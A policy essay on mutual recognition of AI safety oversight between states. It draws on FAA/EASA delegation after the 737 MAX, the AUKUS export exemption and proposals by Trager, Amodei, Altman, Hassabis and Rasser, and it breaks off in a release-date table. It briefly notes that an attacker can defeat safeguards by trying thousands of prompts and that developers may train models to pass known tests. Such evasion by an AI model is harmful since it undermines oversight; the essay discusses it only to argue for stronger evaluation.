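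Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and managers are prohibited from interfering with those employees' work. The FAA cannot delegate certain safety findings until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. These measures address specific failures in the MAX case, but they depend on the FAA having enough experts to understand what manufacturers disclose.

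EASA also became much more involved in validating new Boeing programs such as the 777X, particularly their flight controls, avionics and human factors, according to Sofema Aviation Services (2026), a training company. The FAA and EASA still rely on each other, however. In June 2026 they announced regular leadership reviews to speed up approvals of advanced aircraft, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026). Boeing also kept developing the 737 under the old certificate. In October 2026 it held a final meeting with the FAA on the MAX 10, according to Ostrower's *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10*.

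#### Boeing's delegated powers in 2025 and 2026

The FAA restricted Boeing's delegation but never ended it entirely. In 2019 it stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for newly built MAX airplanes, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authorization for three years. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 airplanes in alternating weeks, as FAA (2025) announced.

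After eight months of data, the FAA found that both were reporting comparable production quality. It therefore allowed Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates for all new MAX and 787 airplanes from July 20, 2026 (FAA, 2026). Government inspectors continue to monitor the factories. According to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026), the agency had also raised the monthly production limit for the MAX from 38 to 47. It had imposed the limit after a panel came off a MAX in flight in January 2024.

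Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test whether Boeing's inspectors had become more lenient than the government's, but both groups were checking finished airplanes against an approved design. In 2018, every MAX could have matched its design perfectly and still had a dangerous MCAS. The results from 2025 and 2026 therefore support trusting Boeing's final production checks, but they are much weaker evidence of how its employees would judge a new flight-control function.

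### How far the comparison with AI holds

Aviation authorities can judge their methods against a record of crashes. In the five years before the international review, airliners averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Investigators can also learn what went wrong in a crash from the wreckage and flight recordings. This record helps explain the appeal of an aviation-style agency for AI, but AI regulators have no comparable data on weapons. A government might never learn whether a model helped an attacker, and a long period without an attack could mean that the safeguards worked or that nobody capable had tried. A recognizing state would therefore need to see more of the test evidence than aviation authorities usually request from each other.

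Aviation's test methods are also more stable than AI's. Engineers can measure the force on a control or the strength of a wing in much the same way for decades, but AI benchmarks can become too easy within months. A certifying state should not let a new model qualify under old tests because an earlier model in the same family passed them. Even in aviation, this practice left parts of the modern 737 under standards from 1967.

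The most important difference is that weapons misuse is deliberate. Aircraft safety assessments often multiply the probabilities of separate events. To reach the required figure of one in ten million for a hazardous MCAS failure, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand probability of the airplane being in a particular range of flight conditions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not a standard use of the method. The calculation would be even less suitable for deliberate misuse, because if a model's safeguards fail for only one prompt in a thousand, an attacker can try thousands of prompts and share the one that works. A low failure rate in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from misuse.

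The MAX's lesson about unchanged parts does apply to AI. Suppose a developer connects a model to existing software that designs DNA sequences. Testers may have found each acceptable separately, but the model might help a novice use the software for something dangerous. The developer should have to test the combination, even though neither part has changed. A change plan that required broad weapons-related tests only after retraining would miss this case. The plan should also require those tests when a developer connects a new tool, and should require specialists' involvement if the tests cannot cover the new use.

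Governments should be more cautious than the FAA and EASA about who classifies changes. EASA can dispute an American classification only after processing the application. That may be tolerable for a cabin modification, but an AI developer could irreversibly publish a model's weights before a partner state's audit began. An AI agreement should let the recognizing state challenge the classification before release, with a short deadline so that it can't delay every update. The recognizing state should also keep the power to suspend its acceptance immediately, as China and EASA did in 2019.

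Delegation could still help governments that lack testers. A developer's staff could run routine hacking tests under government supervision, while the testing institute remained responsible for findings about novel abilities and biological weapons. The developer's staff would need a direct, confidential way to contact the institute. If the institute handed more work to the developer, it should tell its partners which findings no longer came from its own experts. EASA's procedures require the FAA to report significant changes in its delegation system, but the institute's partners may also need this information for each AI model.

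The FAA's trial with alternating weeks could work better for AI than it did for airplanes. Boeing and the FAA inspected different aircraft, so a difference in their results could have come from the aircraft themselves, whereas a developer and an institute can test identical copies of the same model. The institute should include some models with known dangerous abilities in the trial, because two teams that agree about harmless updates may still disagree about a dangerous one.

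## Judging a partner's whole control system: the AUKUS arms-export exemption

Aviation authorities recognize each other's systems but still review unfamiliar designs. In August 2024 the United States similarly found that the export controls of Australia and the United Kingdom matched its own closely enough to end licensing for most commercial arms trade among the three countries. The three had formed the AUKUS security partnership in 2021, first to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and also to develop other advanced military technology together, including AI and cyber capabilities.

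The AUKUS exemption recognizes a partner's whole control system in a field close to AI weapons risk. The goods are dangerous, much of the information about them is secret, and a government can't undo a leak of technical data. Under the exemption, the United States trusts Britain to keep American technology away from third parties. But recognizing British oversight of AI would also mean trusting Britain to judge how dangerous a model is, which requires scientific skill as well as good law enforcement.

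### The legal test

Congress set the test in a law of December 22, 2023, which is now part of the U.S. Code. It gave the president 120 days to determine whether either country had export controls "comparable to those of the United States". For American military goods and services, the foreign system had to include:

- American approval before anyone sends the goods on to a third country
- binding promises from users about how they will use the goods and whom they will pass them to
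- a watchlist of suspicious buyers, and the sharing of documents with American law enforcement
- a control list that covers everything exported under the exemption
- controls on technology sent by phone or electronically
- controls on giving unclassified military information to foreigners
- rules on violations and penalties

The country also had to control military training and exempt the United States from its own licensing. Congress took the seven elements from a general test it had written in 2000. It left out two others, which covered arms brokering and working with American agencies to stop third countries from acquiring weapons.

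The president had to justify a positive answer element by element, and the law then required the exemption "immediately". For a negative answer, the president had to name the missing elements and the steps the country should take, then reassess at least every 120 days. The law did not require American officials to watch their British or Australian counterparts at work, although the FDA had watched European inspectors at work before relying on them.

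### From the first deadline to the determination

The first 120 days ended on April 20, 2024. The State Department updated Congress but did not certify either country (Harris, 2024, *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?*). According to The Japan Times (2024), the department fully expected to finalize the exemptions within another 120 days.

Australia had passed the necessary law by then. In March 2024 its parliament created offenses for supplying controlled technology to foreigners inside Australia without a permit, for passing on controlled goods and technology already exported from Australia, and for providing certain military services to foreigners abroad. It exempted Britain and the United States from the new permit rules. Britain issued an open license that lets exporters send most controlled military goods to approved recipients in the other two countries without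 applying for a license each time.

On August 15 the State Department told Congress that the Australian and British export control systems were comparable to the American one, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New AUKUS Defense Trade Exemption to Take Effect Sept. 1* (2024). All three countries now had reciprocal exemptions, as *AUKUS States Advance Their Partnership* (2025) explains. The American exemption covers most items under the State Department's arms regulations, according to *Major Export Controls Revisions and the AUKUS Trilateral Security Partnership* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2024).

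Under 22 CFR 126.7 (eCFR, *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*), an exporter needs no license if the transfer stays within the three countries, everyone involved is eligible, the item is not on an excluded list, and the value is below the amounts at which Congress traditionally receives notice of an arms sale. The exemption does not cover manufacturing significant military equipment abroad.

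### What the United States kept under its own control

The statute itself bars exemptions for complete rockets or drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers, biological and toxic agents on the US Munitions List, and items specific to designing and testing nuclear weapons. The United States therefore still decides case by case on biological agents, the subject that worries many AI testers most, even after finding its closest allies' systems comparable.

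The State Department added further exclusions for policy reasons. Its Excluded Technology List names the military goods and services that still need a license. *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), the rule that put the exemption into force, shortened a draft of this list, for example by dropping a general exclusion for source code. But the department also added some classified intelligence equipment after consulting the Defense Department. Australia and Britain keep their own excluded lists, and the three do not fully match because each builds on a different national control list.

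British and Australian companies must also become Authorized Users. They apply through their own governments, accept compliance terms, and need approval from both their own government and the State Department. American companies need only be registered with the department and eligible for licenses. During the consultation, one commenter called a second American check counterproductive. The State Department replied that approval by both governments ensures comprehensive vetting. It had accepted the British system as a whole, but did not yet rely on the British government's judgment of individual companies.

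The department also refused to accept compliance with another country's record-keeping rules in place of its own. A British company that uses the exemption must keep the records American law requires. If it makes a product from American technical data received under the exemption, it needs American authorization to send that product to a country outside AUKUS.

The president can suspend the exemption either if the partner's controls are no longer comparable and a substantial change makes suspension necessary to protect vital American interests, or if the partner has stopped exempting the United States. The president must justify the suspension to Congress and describe what both sides are doing to resolve the issue. The exemption expires after 15 years unless the secretary of state renews it for another five. Adding to the excluded list is much easier than suspending a country's exemption,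 so it is likely to be the more practical response if trust declines only a little.

None of this protects the partners from controls under other laws, such as the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models.

### Results up to 2026

By the end of 2025, more than 700 British and Australian organizations had become Authorized Users, according to the State Department's final rule in the Federal Register (2025). The department expected far fewer license applications as a result, but this is a forecast, not a count of licenses avoided. For three months, it compared license requests for the two countries with the excluded list, which ruled out the exemption for about 18% of them. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. The other 82% would not all have qualified, because a transfer's value or recipient can also disqualify it.

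The exemption is also limited to sales by companies. A State Department official testified in 2023 that the "vast majority" of American defense trade with Australia goes through government-to-government sales. The department told the Congressional Research Service that it was not changing the process for those sales, according to the Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026).

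Companies complained that enrollment was slow and burdensome, that the three countries' exclusion lists differed, and that the exemption did not cover contractors who accompany troops overseas. The final rule addressed the last complaint with a separate exemption for goods that support the three countries' armed forces on deployment. It also made national government departments eligible without being on the user list, and the State Department simplified the compliance terms.

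The department also refused a request from two commenters for a narrower exclusion for missile technology. One of them argued that industry regularly interprets the international missile-control rules anyway. The department answered that a mistake in a license application carries less risk than a mistake by an exporter deciding alone whether an item qualifies. An official can catch an error in an application before the item leaves the country, but an exporter's own error may go unnoticed until much later. An exemption therefore needs simpler and often broader exclusions than a licensing system does. A recognition agreement would need them too if AI developers decided for themselves whether it covered a model.

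A December 2025 law requires the State Department to review the excluded list within 180 days and then every year for five years, and to justify each item it adds or removes, according to Counsel Stack's *Control of arms exports and imports*. The law also ended the duty to notify Congress of large sales under the exemption. In June 2026, however, the regulation still contained the value limit, so a company with a very large order still needed a license.

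### Was "comparable" a technical judgment?

There is good evidence that the criteria mattered. The State Department let the first deadline pass without granting the exemption, although the White House and senior members of Congress wanted it, and Australia created new crimes to meet the test. An older case supports the same conclusion. In April 1999 the United States removed several items from Canada's exemption after unauthorized exports of American military goods. Canada agreed to improve its controls, and the State Department significantly widened the exemption again in 2001, after Canada had made the improvements.

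But the choice of which countries could be assessed was political. In 2010 GAO compared the export controls of six allies (Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan) with the American system. The 2023 law offered its new exemption only to Australia and Britain, the American partners in a project to counter China. When commenters asked the State Department to include Canada, it replied that the law did not provide for this, and did not claim that Canadian controls were weaker.

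Critics in Congress thought the department was too cautious. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, welcomed a "long overdue" exemption but objected that it left out too many important items, the trade newsletter WTTL reported. Two senior House Republicans argued that the remaining restrictions could hinder competition with China (Robertson, 2024, *House leaders urge White House to share more tech with Australia, UK*). Two commenters instead opposed the whole exemption because they feared an unsecured trade in munitions. The department pointed to the security standards the three countries share.

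Both sides have a point. If British controls are comparable, vetting British companies twice is odd. But the statutory test mostly compares laws and procedures, and a country can have severe penalties in law that it seldom imposes. The checks on individual companies make up for some of what the test did not measure. It seems that politics determined the candidates and the timetable, that technical criteria determined what the candidates had to change, and that "comparable" meant good enough for most items.

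### Narrower and temporary judgments

A state can also recognize a partner's controls for one technology at a time. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department introduced new controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and some other technologies, and a license exception called Implemented Export Controls. The exception applies to countries that have adopted equivalent controls on the same item, so a country can qualify for quantum computers but not for a particular chipmaking tool. This approach requires more decisions than the AUKUS exemption, but each one is easier to check. A country also does not have to be a close military partner to qualify.

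Commerce also uses judgments about whole countries as a threat. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that countries tolerating evasion of its new chip rules could lose status in the American export-control system. The rule names Singapore among five countries where the risk of chip diversion is higher than normal. Singapore also has one of the more active AI testing institutes, so another government could reasonably trust Singapore's test results and still doubt its control over exports.

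The European Union has long used partial recognition in finance. The European Commission can decide that another country's rules and supervision are equivalent to the EU's, which gives that country's firms easier access to the European market or lets European firms use their services. Each decision covers one purpose, so a country may be equivalent for clearing houses, which guarantee trades if a buyer or seller defaults, but not for stock exchanges.

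These decisions can carry conditions and end dates. In 2016 the Commission recognized American rules for derivatives clearing houses, but only for clearing houses whose own rules met additional standards, such as those on collateral. After Britain left the EU, the Commission recognized British clearing houses until June 2022, then extended this to 2025 and later to 2028. It extended recognition because European banks depended on these clearing houses, but kept it temporary because the EU wanted to reduce that dependence. A short end date can be a safeguard or a means of pressure, as when the Commission let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse in mid-2019 during a dispute over a wider treaty with Switzerland.

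Recognition can also end because the recognizing side changes its own rules. In July 2019 the European Commission withdrew equivalence for credit rating agencies from Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore because the EU had raised its standards and those countries' rules did not meet them. The recognizing side would often change its rules for AI, so an agreement would need to give a partner time to catch up, unless the old method had missed a serious danger.

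### Products and developers that did not exist at the time

The AUKUS exemption covers a military product invented in 2026 from its first day unless it matches an entry on the excluded list, even though nobody had it in mind when the United States assessed its partners. A new British company, however, cannot use the exemption until both governments have approved it.

The rule for products works tolerably well because the excluded list can describe many weapons by their physical properties. An engineer can calculate whether a new drone will carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers, but an AI developer can't calculate in the same way whether a new model will help a novice make a virus. If an AI agreement accepted every new model not on an excluded list, the list would always be based on the dangers of earlier models.

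Governments could reverse the rule for new base models. If Canada recognized the European system of AI oversight, for example, that recognition would automatically cover updates to models that European officials had already assessed. It would cover a new base model only after Canada had received the officials' findings and had a fixed number of days to object. Similarly, for items outside the AUKUS exemption, the law sets a target of 30 or 45 days for a license decision, depending on the type of application.

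A regulator that supervised three large companies well when its partner assessed it might struggle as new developers appear, if it has to supervise ten companies or a small one that publishes its model's weights and has no compliance staff. Requiring both governments to approve each developer, as AUKUS does with companies, would bring back much of the work that recognition should save. Under a lighter rule, the certifying state would notify its partners of every new frontier developer and treat that developer's models as outside the agreement until the state's inspectors had completed one full assessment. The partners could then use that assessment to check whether the system they had recognized still worked for a company it was not designed around.

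## Proposals to certify countries for AI oversight

The AUKUS exemption rests on one government's judgment of two allies. If 20 governments wanted to recognize each other's oversight of AI in the same way, each would have to assess 19 others, for 380 assessments in total. An international body could instead examine each country once and give everyone the result. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a plan for such a body. Its twelve authors came mainly from universities and research institutes, and two worked at Microsoft.

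### An organization that certifies states

Trager and colleagues call the body the International AI Organization. It would certify states, not companies or individual models, and the system would work in four steps:

1. The organization and national regulators agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and licenses its developers.
3. The organization checks whether the state has adopted the standards and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the state.
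4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell uncertified states specialized chips and other things needed to build AI.

The proposal outlines an example licensing system with three kinds of license. A developer would need one for each model trained with more than, say, 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold that California later chose. The developer would have to describe the model to the regulator before building it, and either the developer or a third party would evaluate the risks. Companies that train such models would also need a general license. Data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need their own license, and would have to turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

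States could make imposing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Under most international agreements, somebody has to decide to punish a violator, and each government would prefer to leave that to another. Here the punishment would be automatic, and a government that wanted to spare the violator would have to get the rules changed. However, the system would depend on a few large markets, and Trager and colleagues warn that if one of them left, others might follow.

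A country that could not afford its own regulator could ask the organization to monitor its developers, but would still impose any penalties itself.

Certifying countries would be system recognition with a shared assessor. The certificate would cover the regulator, so a new version of a model would not affect the certificate, and the regulator would have to deal with the update. The plan therefore suits frequent updates if the regulator is good, but partner states might not learn that a regulator is poor until the next audit.

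### The models in aviation, shipping and finance

The plan borrows from three existing systems, including those for aviation and shipping. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how states supervise aviation and publishes how far each complies with its standards. It imposes no penalties itself, but the United States, China and the European Union restrict airlines or crews from countries that fall short. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, also audits its members. Foreign ports may detain ships from a country that fails to meet key standards, or refuse them entry.

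The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, checks whether a country has the right laws and whether those laws achieve 11 "immediate outcomes". It puts countries with weak controls on a gray or black list. A similar assessor for AI would check whether the law requires testing models for weapons risk and whether those tests have ever led a regulator to hold back a model.

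Trager and colleagues cite two figures in favor of these systems. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers grew several thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the task force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither figure shows what the audits achieved. Aircraft, engines and navigation also improved greatly between 1944 and 2019. The second figure measures compliance with the rules, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess.

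Audits are also limited because a regulator can have good laws and trained staff and still not understand a dangerous design, as the 737 MAX showed.

Trade penalties would also be harder to apply to AI than to shipping. A port inspector can look up a ship's flag, but a customs officer cannot tell which model helped design a toy or write the software in a car. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical products, and that export controls would have to keep evolving. An import ban would probably work best against a model that a company openly sells as an online service, and worst against one whose weights anyone can download.

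### Secrets, rival powers and trade law

The great powers broadly agree on preventing plane crashes and the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests differ more on AI. Trager and colleagues expect some states to see the organization as a way to learn what rival companies can do. They therefore want it to deal only with national regulators, who would deal with the companies.

That protects secrets during inspections, but writing the standards may also require secret knowledge. For example, setting a sensible limit on computing power requires knowing how much the best developers can now achieve with a given amount. The organization could use confidentiality agreements and private briefings, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did when it began to accept material from national intelligence services. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason.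 The paper predicts that this would persuade fewer governments. The classified American hacking benchmark would have the same problem.

Proponents are fairly optimistic that the proposed trade ban would comply with trade law. World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions that protect life, health or essential security, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. A dispute panel could still ask whether the ban contributes to safety and whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available, and the answer would depend on the details.

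Alternatively, a group of friendly states could begin on its own. Its members would share more information and could agree faster, but other countries would have less reason to see the standards as legitimate.

### What the heads of AI companies proposed in 2026

The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each called for outside testing of frontier models in June and July 2026, in the weeks around the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, all three wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, but they disagreed about whether the government alone should have the final say.

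Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on June 10 proposing AI oversight modeled on the FAA. Frontier models would have to pass technical tests and audits, and the government should ensure that a release is "blocked or reversed" if a model threatens public safety. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, qualified third parties would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside the essay, aimed mainly at the US federal government.

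Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a US-led international forum that, according to Axios, would certify countries, companies and safety standards, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Axios compares the forum to the IAEA. It would also set standards, analyze capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to the passage quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Altman raised the idea with heads of government at the G7 summit, as Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported on June 17, and set it out in the Financial Times on July 1.

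OpenAI had also published a plan for American oversight in early June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in that plan cannot block a model, and that most of what the system would need has yet to be built. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, presents American state laws and federal efforts as groundwork for a US-led global framework in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026).

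On July 14 Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

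The body would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Companies would probably provide most of its money. Most board members would be independent to limit the companies' influence, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Hassabis told Axios that the body should ideally start work before the end of the year.

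| Proposal | Who would judge | Power over a release | What another state could recognize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | International organization | None directly; states license models and restrict trade | A country's oversight system |
| Amodei | Federal agency, with third-party testers | Can block or reverse it | A model finding and a release decision; later perhaps the American system |
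| Altman | International forum led by the United States | Controls access to models for participants | A country's system or a company's process, if the forum examines them properly |
| Hassabis | Industry-funded standards body under federal oversight | None at first; later a condition for the US market | A model finding |

Of the three chief executives, only Altman proposed something that could be used to certify countries. What a certificate would show depends largely on what "follow the rules" means. If a country only had to sign a declaration and keep its users from breaking the forum's conditions, its certificate would show that it was an acceptable customer, but not that its officials could tell whether a model helps people make weapons. The forum might also hesitate to reject a country that buys a lot of American AI.

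Hassabis's plan would give foreign governments the most usable result soonest. Canada, for example, could use a finding about one model without first assessing American law. A company would qualify as a "Frontier Lab" because its model scored high on the benchmarks, so the title would not certify the company's processes. The body proposed in the plan would only encourage good security and staff vetting.

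An agency like the one Amodei wants would have the power to act on its findings, and foreign governments would value that power. But they would still need to see how the agency used it, and a new agency would have no track record.

Companies that write the rules may favor themselves. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle with one. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) proposes bringing governments and civil society into the standards process and making the resulting standards enforceable.

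### An American agency that allies could recognize

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) addresses recognition between allies more directly. Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organization, wants Congress to make the American testing center an independent agency. The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, have outside experts validate the results and publish written findings. If somebody reported an acute danger in a model already on sale, the agency would have 72 hours to conduct an emergency review. It could then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days.

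The agency's remedy would depend on the danger. For a minor way around the safeguards, it might require only a patch. If a model gave moderate help to criminals, the agency could limit who may use it and require better records. It could impose temporary restrictions on a model with a highly dangerous ability and weak safeguards. An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

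The center is currently far too small for this. Rasser reports that it has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. He cites an estimate that it needs $84 million a year. It has still conducted more than 40 evaluations.

Rasser suggests that allies first recognize each other's security evaluations, then adopt common test standards, and in the long run coordinate export controls. They would start with NAAIMES, the network of testing institutes, and expand it to include India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

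Starting with recognition is questionable, because the Common Criteria members had trouble comparing certificates until they agreed on shared profiles. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends exchanges on methods and joint evaluations before any gradual move towards recognizing results. Starting with recognition could still make sense for a narrow set of tests that two institutes have already run on the same model.

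Rasser also does not set a test that allies would have to pass, and notes only that most allied institutes lack access to models, computing power and staff with security clearances. Those three would be a reasonable minimum, but few allies could meet it. At first, allies would therefore mostly rely on American findings, and the United States would rarely need theirs.

The two sides might also mean different things by a finding. Under this plan, a restriction ends if the government cannot prove it is necessary. That protects companies from arbitrary orders, but an ally could not treat the end of a restriction as evidence that the model is safe, because the agency might have run out of time.

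### What an assessor would look at

The seven criteria that the FDA applied to European inspectorates are a good basis for assessing a country's oversight of AI. An assessor would have to add a criterion for access to models, because an AI tester may need a company's permission, whereas a medicine inspector can walk into a factory. The table lists six subjects and compares them with the most detailed public attempt to rate countries, the framework in the report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference.

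| Subject | What an assessor could ask for | What the framework records |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Laws on access to models and on stopping or recalling them | Whether a regulator has powers over AI, and whether arrangements for suspension or withdrawal exist |
| Staff | Number of specialists in each field, and a chance to watch them test a model | Whether the country has a safety institute, a published budget and training for officials |
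| Access to models | Models received before release, with dates and the state of their safeguards | Whether rules or procedures for assessment before release exist |
| Independence | Financial ties, rules on dismissal, and cases in which superiors overruled testers | Whether some systems need a third-party assessment |
| Enforcement | Decisions on dangerous models, including decisions not to act | Penalties, bans and investigations concerning AI products since 2024 |
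| Secrets | Security clearances, protected computers and past leaks | Nothing |

None of the main candidates would do well on all six. Britain and the United States fall short on legal powers, and the European Commission falls short on its enforcement record.

### A worked example with 24 countries

The report by the World Internet Conference covers 24 countries, including the United States, China and Ethiopia, and uses evidence up to August 31, 2026. Researchers answered 130 factual yes-or-no questions about each country. They combined the answers into 22 indicators and graded each indicator S, A, B, C or D, with S the highest. A grade of S or A means the country has "relatively stable arrangements".

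About two-thirds of the countries reached that level for writing and updating standards. Fewer than 40% reached it for adversarial testing and safety audits, and only about a fifth for controlling deployment. If these results are roughly right, many governments have written rules for AI but cannot check a model themselves.

The method has several strengths. Researchers had to record a document and a web address for each judgment. They did not count the adoption of a law as proof that anyone enforces it. They also gave no country an overall score, in which good public education could have made up for poor testing.

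But some of the grading rules would mislead a recognizing state. One indicator covers mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution and enforcement across borders. A country can earn an A on it without recognizing anyone else's certificates, if it has worked with another country on an AI investigation, has ruled against a foreign AI provider, and has either a channel for cross-border complaints or rules on market access. A country that has done none of these things, but has joined an international recognition arrangement and signed an AI cooperation agreement, gets a D. The recognition arrangement concerns the accreditation of certifiers and laboratories in general, and does not have to cover AI.

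The indicator for adversarial testing has a different fault, which is that it counts companies' own reports as evidence. A country gets an A, the second-highest grade, if its institutions have published attack tests on particular models and evaluations of whole systems or agents. A government with no testers could get that grade because a developer in its territory had assessed itself.

Enforcement records can also mislead. An authority that punishes a chatbot company for misusing personal data gets credit for acting on AI, but this is little evidence of whether it would recognize a model that helps people make a virus.

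The report leaves out military uses of AI and relies only on public information, which is a serious limitation for weapons testing. Secret tests, like Britain's biology tests of 2024, would earn a country no credit. The report acknowledges that arrangements may exist even if it found no evidence of them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) excludes defense and national security altogether because rules in those areas are often unpublished, so a researcher cannot distinguish a secret rule from a missing one.

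Public ratings can therefore help a government decide which countries to examine more closely. Before relying on a country's oversight, the government would have to send experts with security clearances to read unpublished results and watch a test, much as FDA staff watched European inspectors.

### Countries that mainly import models

Most countries that joined a certification system would be customers for AI developed elsewhere. Trager and colleagues reproduce a count for 2022 in which the United States produced 16 significant machine-learning systems, Britain eight, China three, and no other country more than two. Whether American and Chinese oversight passes matters much more to Kenya or Chile than whether their own does.

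These countries want safe models but also want to keep using the best ones, and an import ban would make those aims conflict. If the organization refused to certify the United States, its members would have to give up most frontier models or ignore their own rules, and many would probably ignore the rules. Threatening a ban is more credible against a small producer, but a system that works mainly against small producers is unfair and misses the main source of risk.

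Altman's forum would instead put pressure on importing countries, because the exporter could withhold models from customers that break the rules. Importing countries would get access and expert analysis, but they would depend even more on a government that cut foreign users off from two models in June. Rasser argues that allies are looking for ways to avoid relying on the United States because its export decisions have become unpredictable. Cheaper Chinese models give them an alternative.

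An importing country would get a better deal if it had a right to see the findings, a vote on the standards and a warning before anyone withdraws a model. It could also ask to send its own specialists to observe tests. The certification organization would offer some of this, since its board would include states without frontier developers and it would help poorer members strengthen their regulators.

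### Objections and possible answers

Certifying 190 countries could be useful even though only a handful have frontier developers. Other countries have data centers where someone could train or run a dangerous model, and companies that modify models with published weights. Thieves could also steal secret weights held there. An assessor could require less of these countries, such as control over large data centers and prompt reporting of incidents, and reserve the full examination for states that approve new models.

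A more serious worry is that countries could comply only on paper. A government can copy a template law within months without ever hiring the specialists, such as virologists, needed to enforce it. The money-laundering assessments show that examiners can look at results as well as laws, but AI regulators have no comparable record of results on weapons. Testing a regulator on an AI model with a known dangerous ability would measure its competence, but not its willingness to stop a powerful company.

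Ratings may also become political. Congress decided which countries could be considered for AUKUS, and an international board could face similar pressure over China or Taiwan. One safeguard would be to separate the experts who write the assessment from the governments that act on it, and to publish as much of the evidence as secrecy allows. Conflicts of interest would remain, as they do in the World Internet Conference's ratings. The writing group came from Chinese institutions, Chinese AI companies contributed, and China was one of the countries rated. One of the three leaders was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who had also co-written the 2023 certification proposal. An American official would be unlikely to accept the grades without checking, although none of this shows that they are biased, and a Chinese official would probably treat a rating from Altman's forum the same way.

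American resistance may be the largest practical obstacle. The US government already opposes burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and its June 2026 executive order rules out the compulsory licensing at the core of the certification plan's example. The United States therefore could not be certified under those standards as they stand. The US government would more easily accept an American-led body, but other countries would then ask who checks that body. Neither Hassabis nor Rasser provides for foreign experts to examine it. Adding such a review would cost little compared with the testing itself and would give allies a reason to trust the results.

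China prefers a broader organization to a club led by Washington. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference. The conference recommends connecting existing rules while letting different systems coexist. The United Nations held its first dialogue on AI governance in Geneva the same month, with a seat for all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. An open body has a better claim to speak for importing countries. But members that distrust each other are unlikely to exchange results on biological weapons, and a standard that everyone can accept may be very low.

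Trager and colleagues consider the two approaches compatible because a global body could set minimum rules and smaller groups could add stricter ones. For weapons risk, rival countries could accept findings about single models more easily than judgments about whole countries. The American center, for example, tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 without needing to trust the Chinese government.

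## The three options compared over one year of model updates

A testing institute can produce only a limited number of findings about single models each year. This limit matters more when developers change their models very often, as they did in 2026.

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list 16 named models on 13 dates between February 5 and November 9. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists about 20 text and coding models between January 14 and November 5. The software version tracker endoflife.date adds two more on November 17. The table gives the day of the month each model became available to outside developers or approved organizations.

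| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January | – | GPT-5.2-Codex (14) |
| February | Opus 4.6 (5), Sonnet 4.6 (17) | GPT-5.3-Codex (24) |
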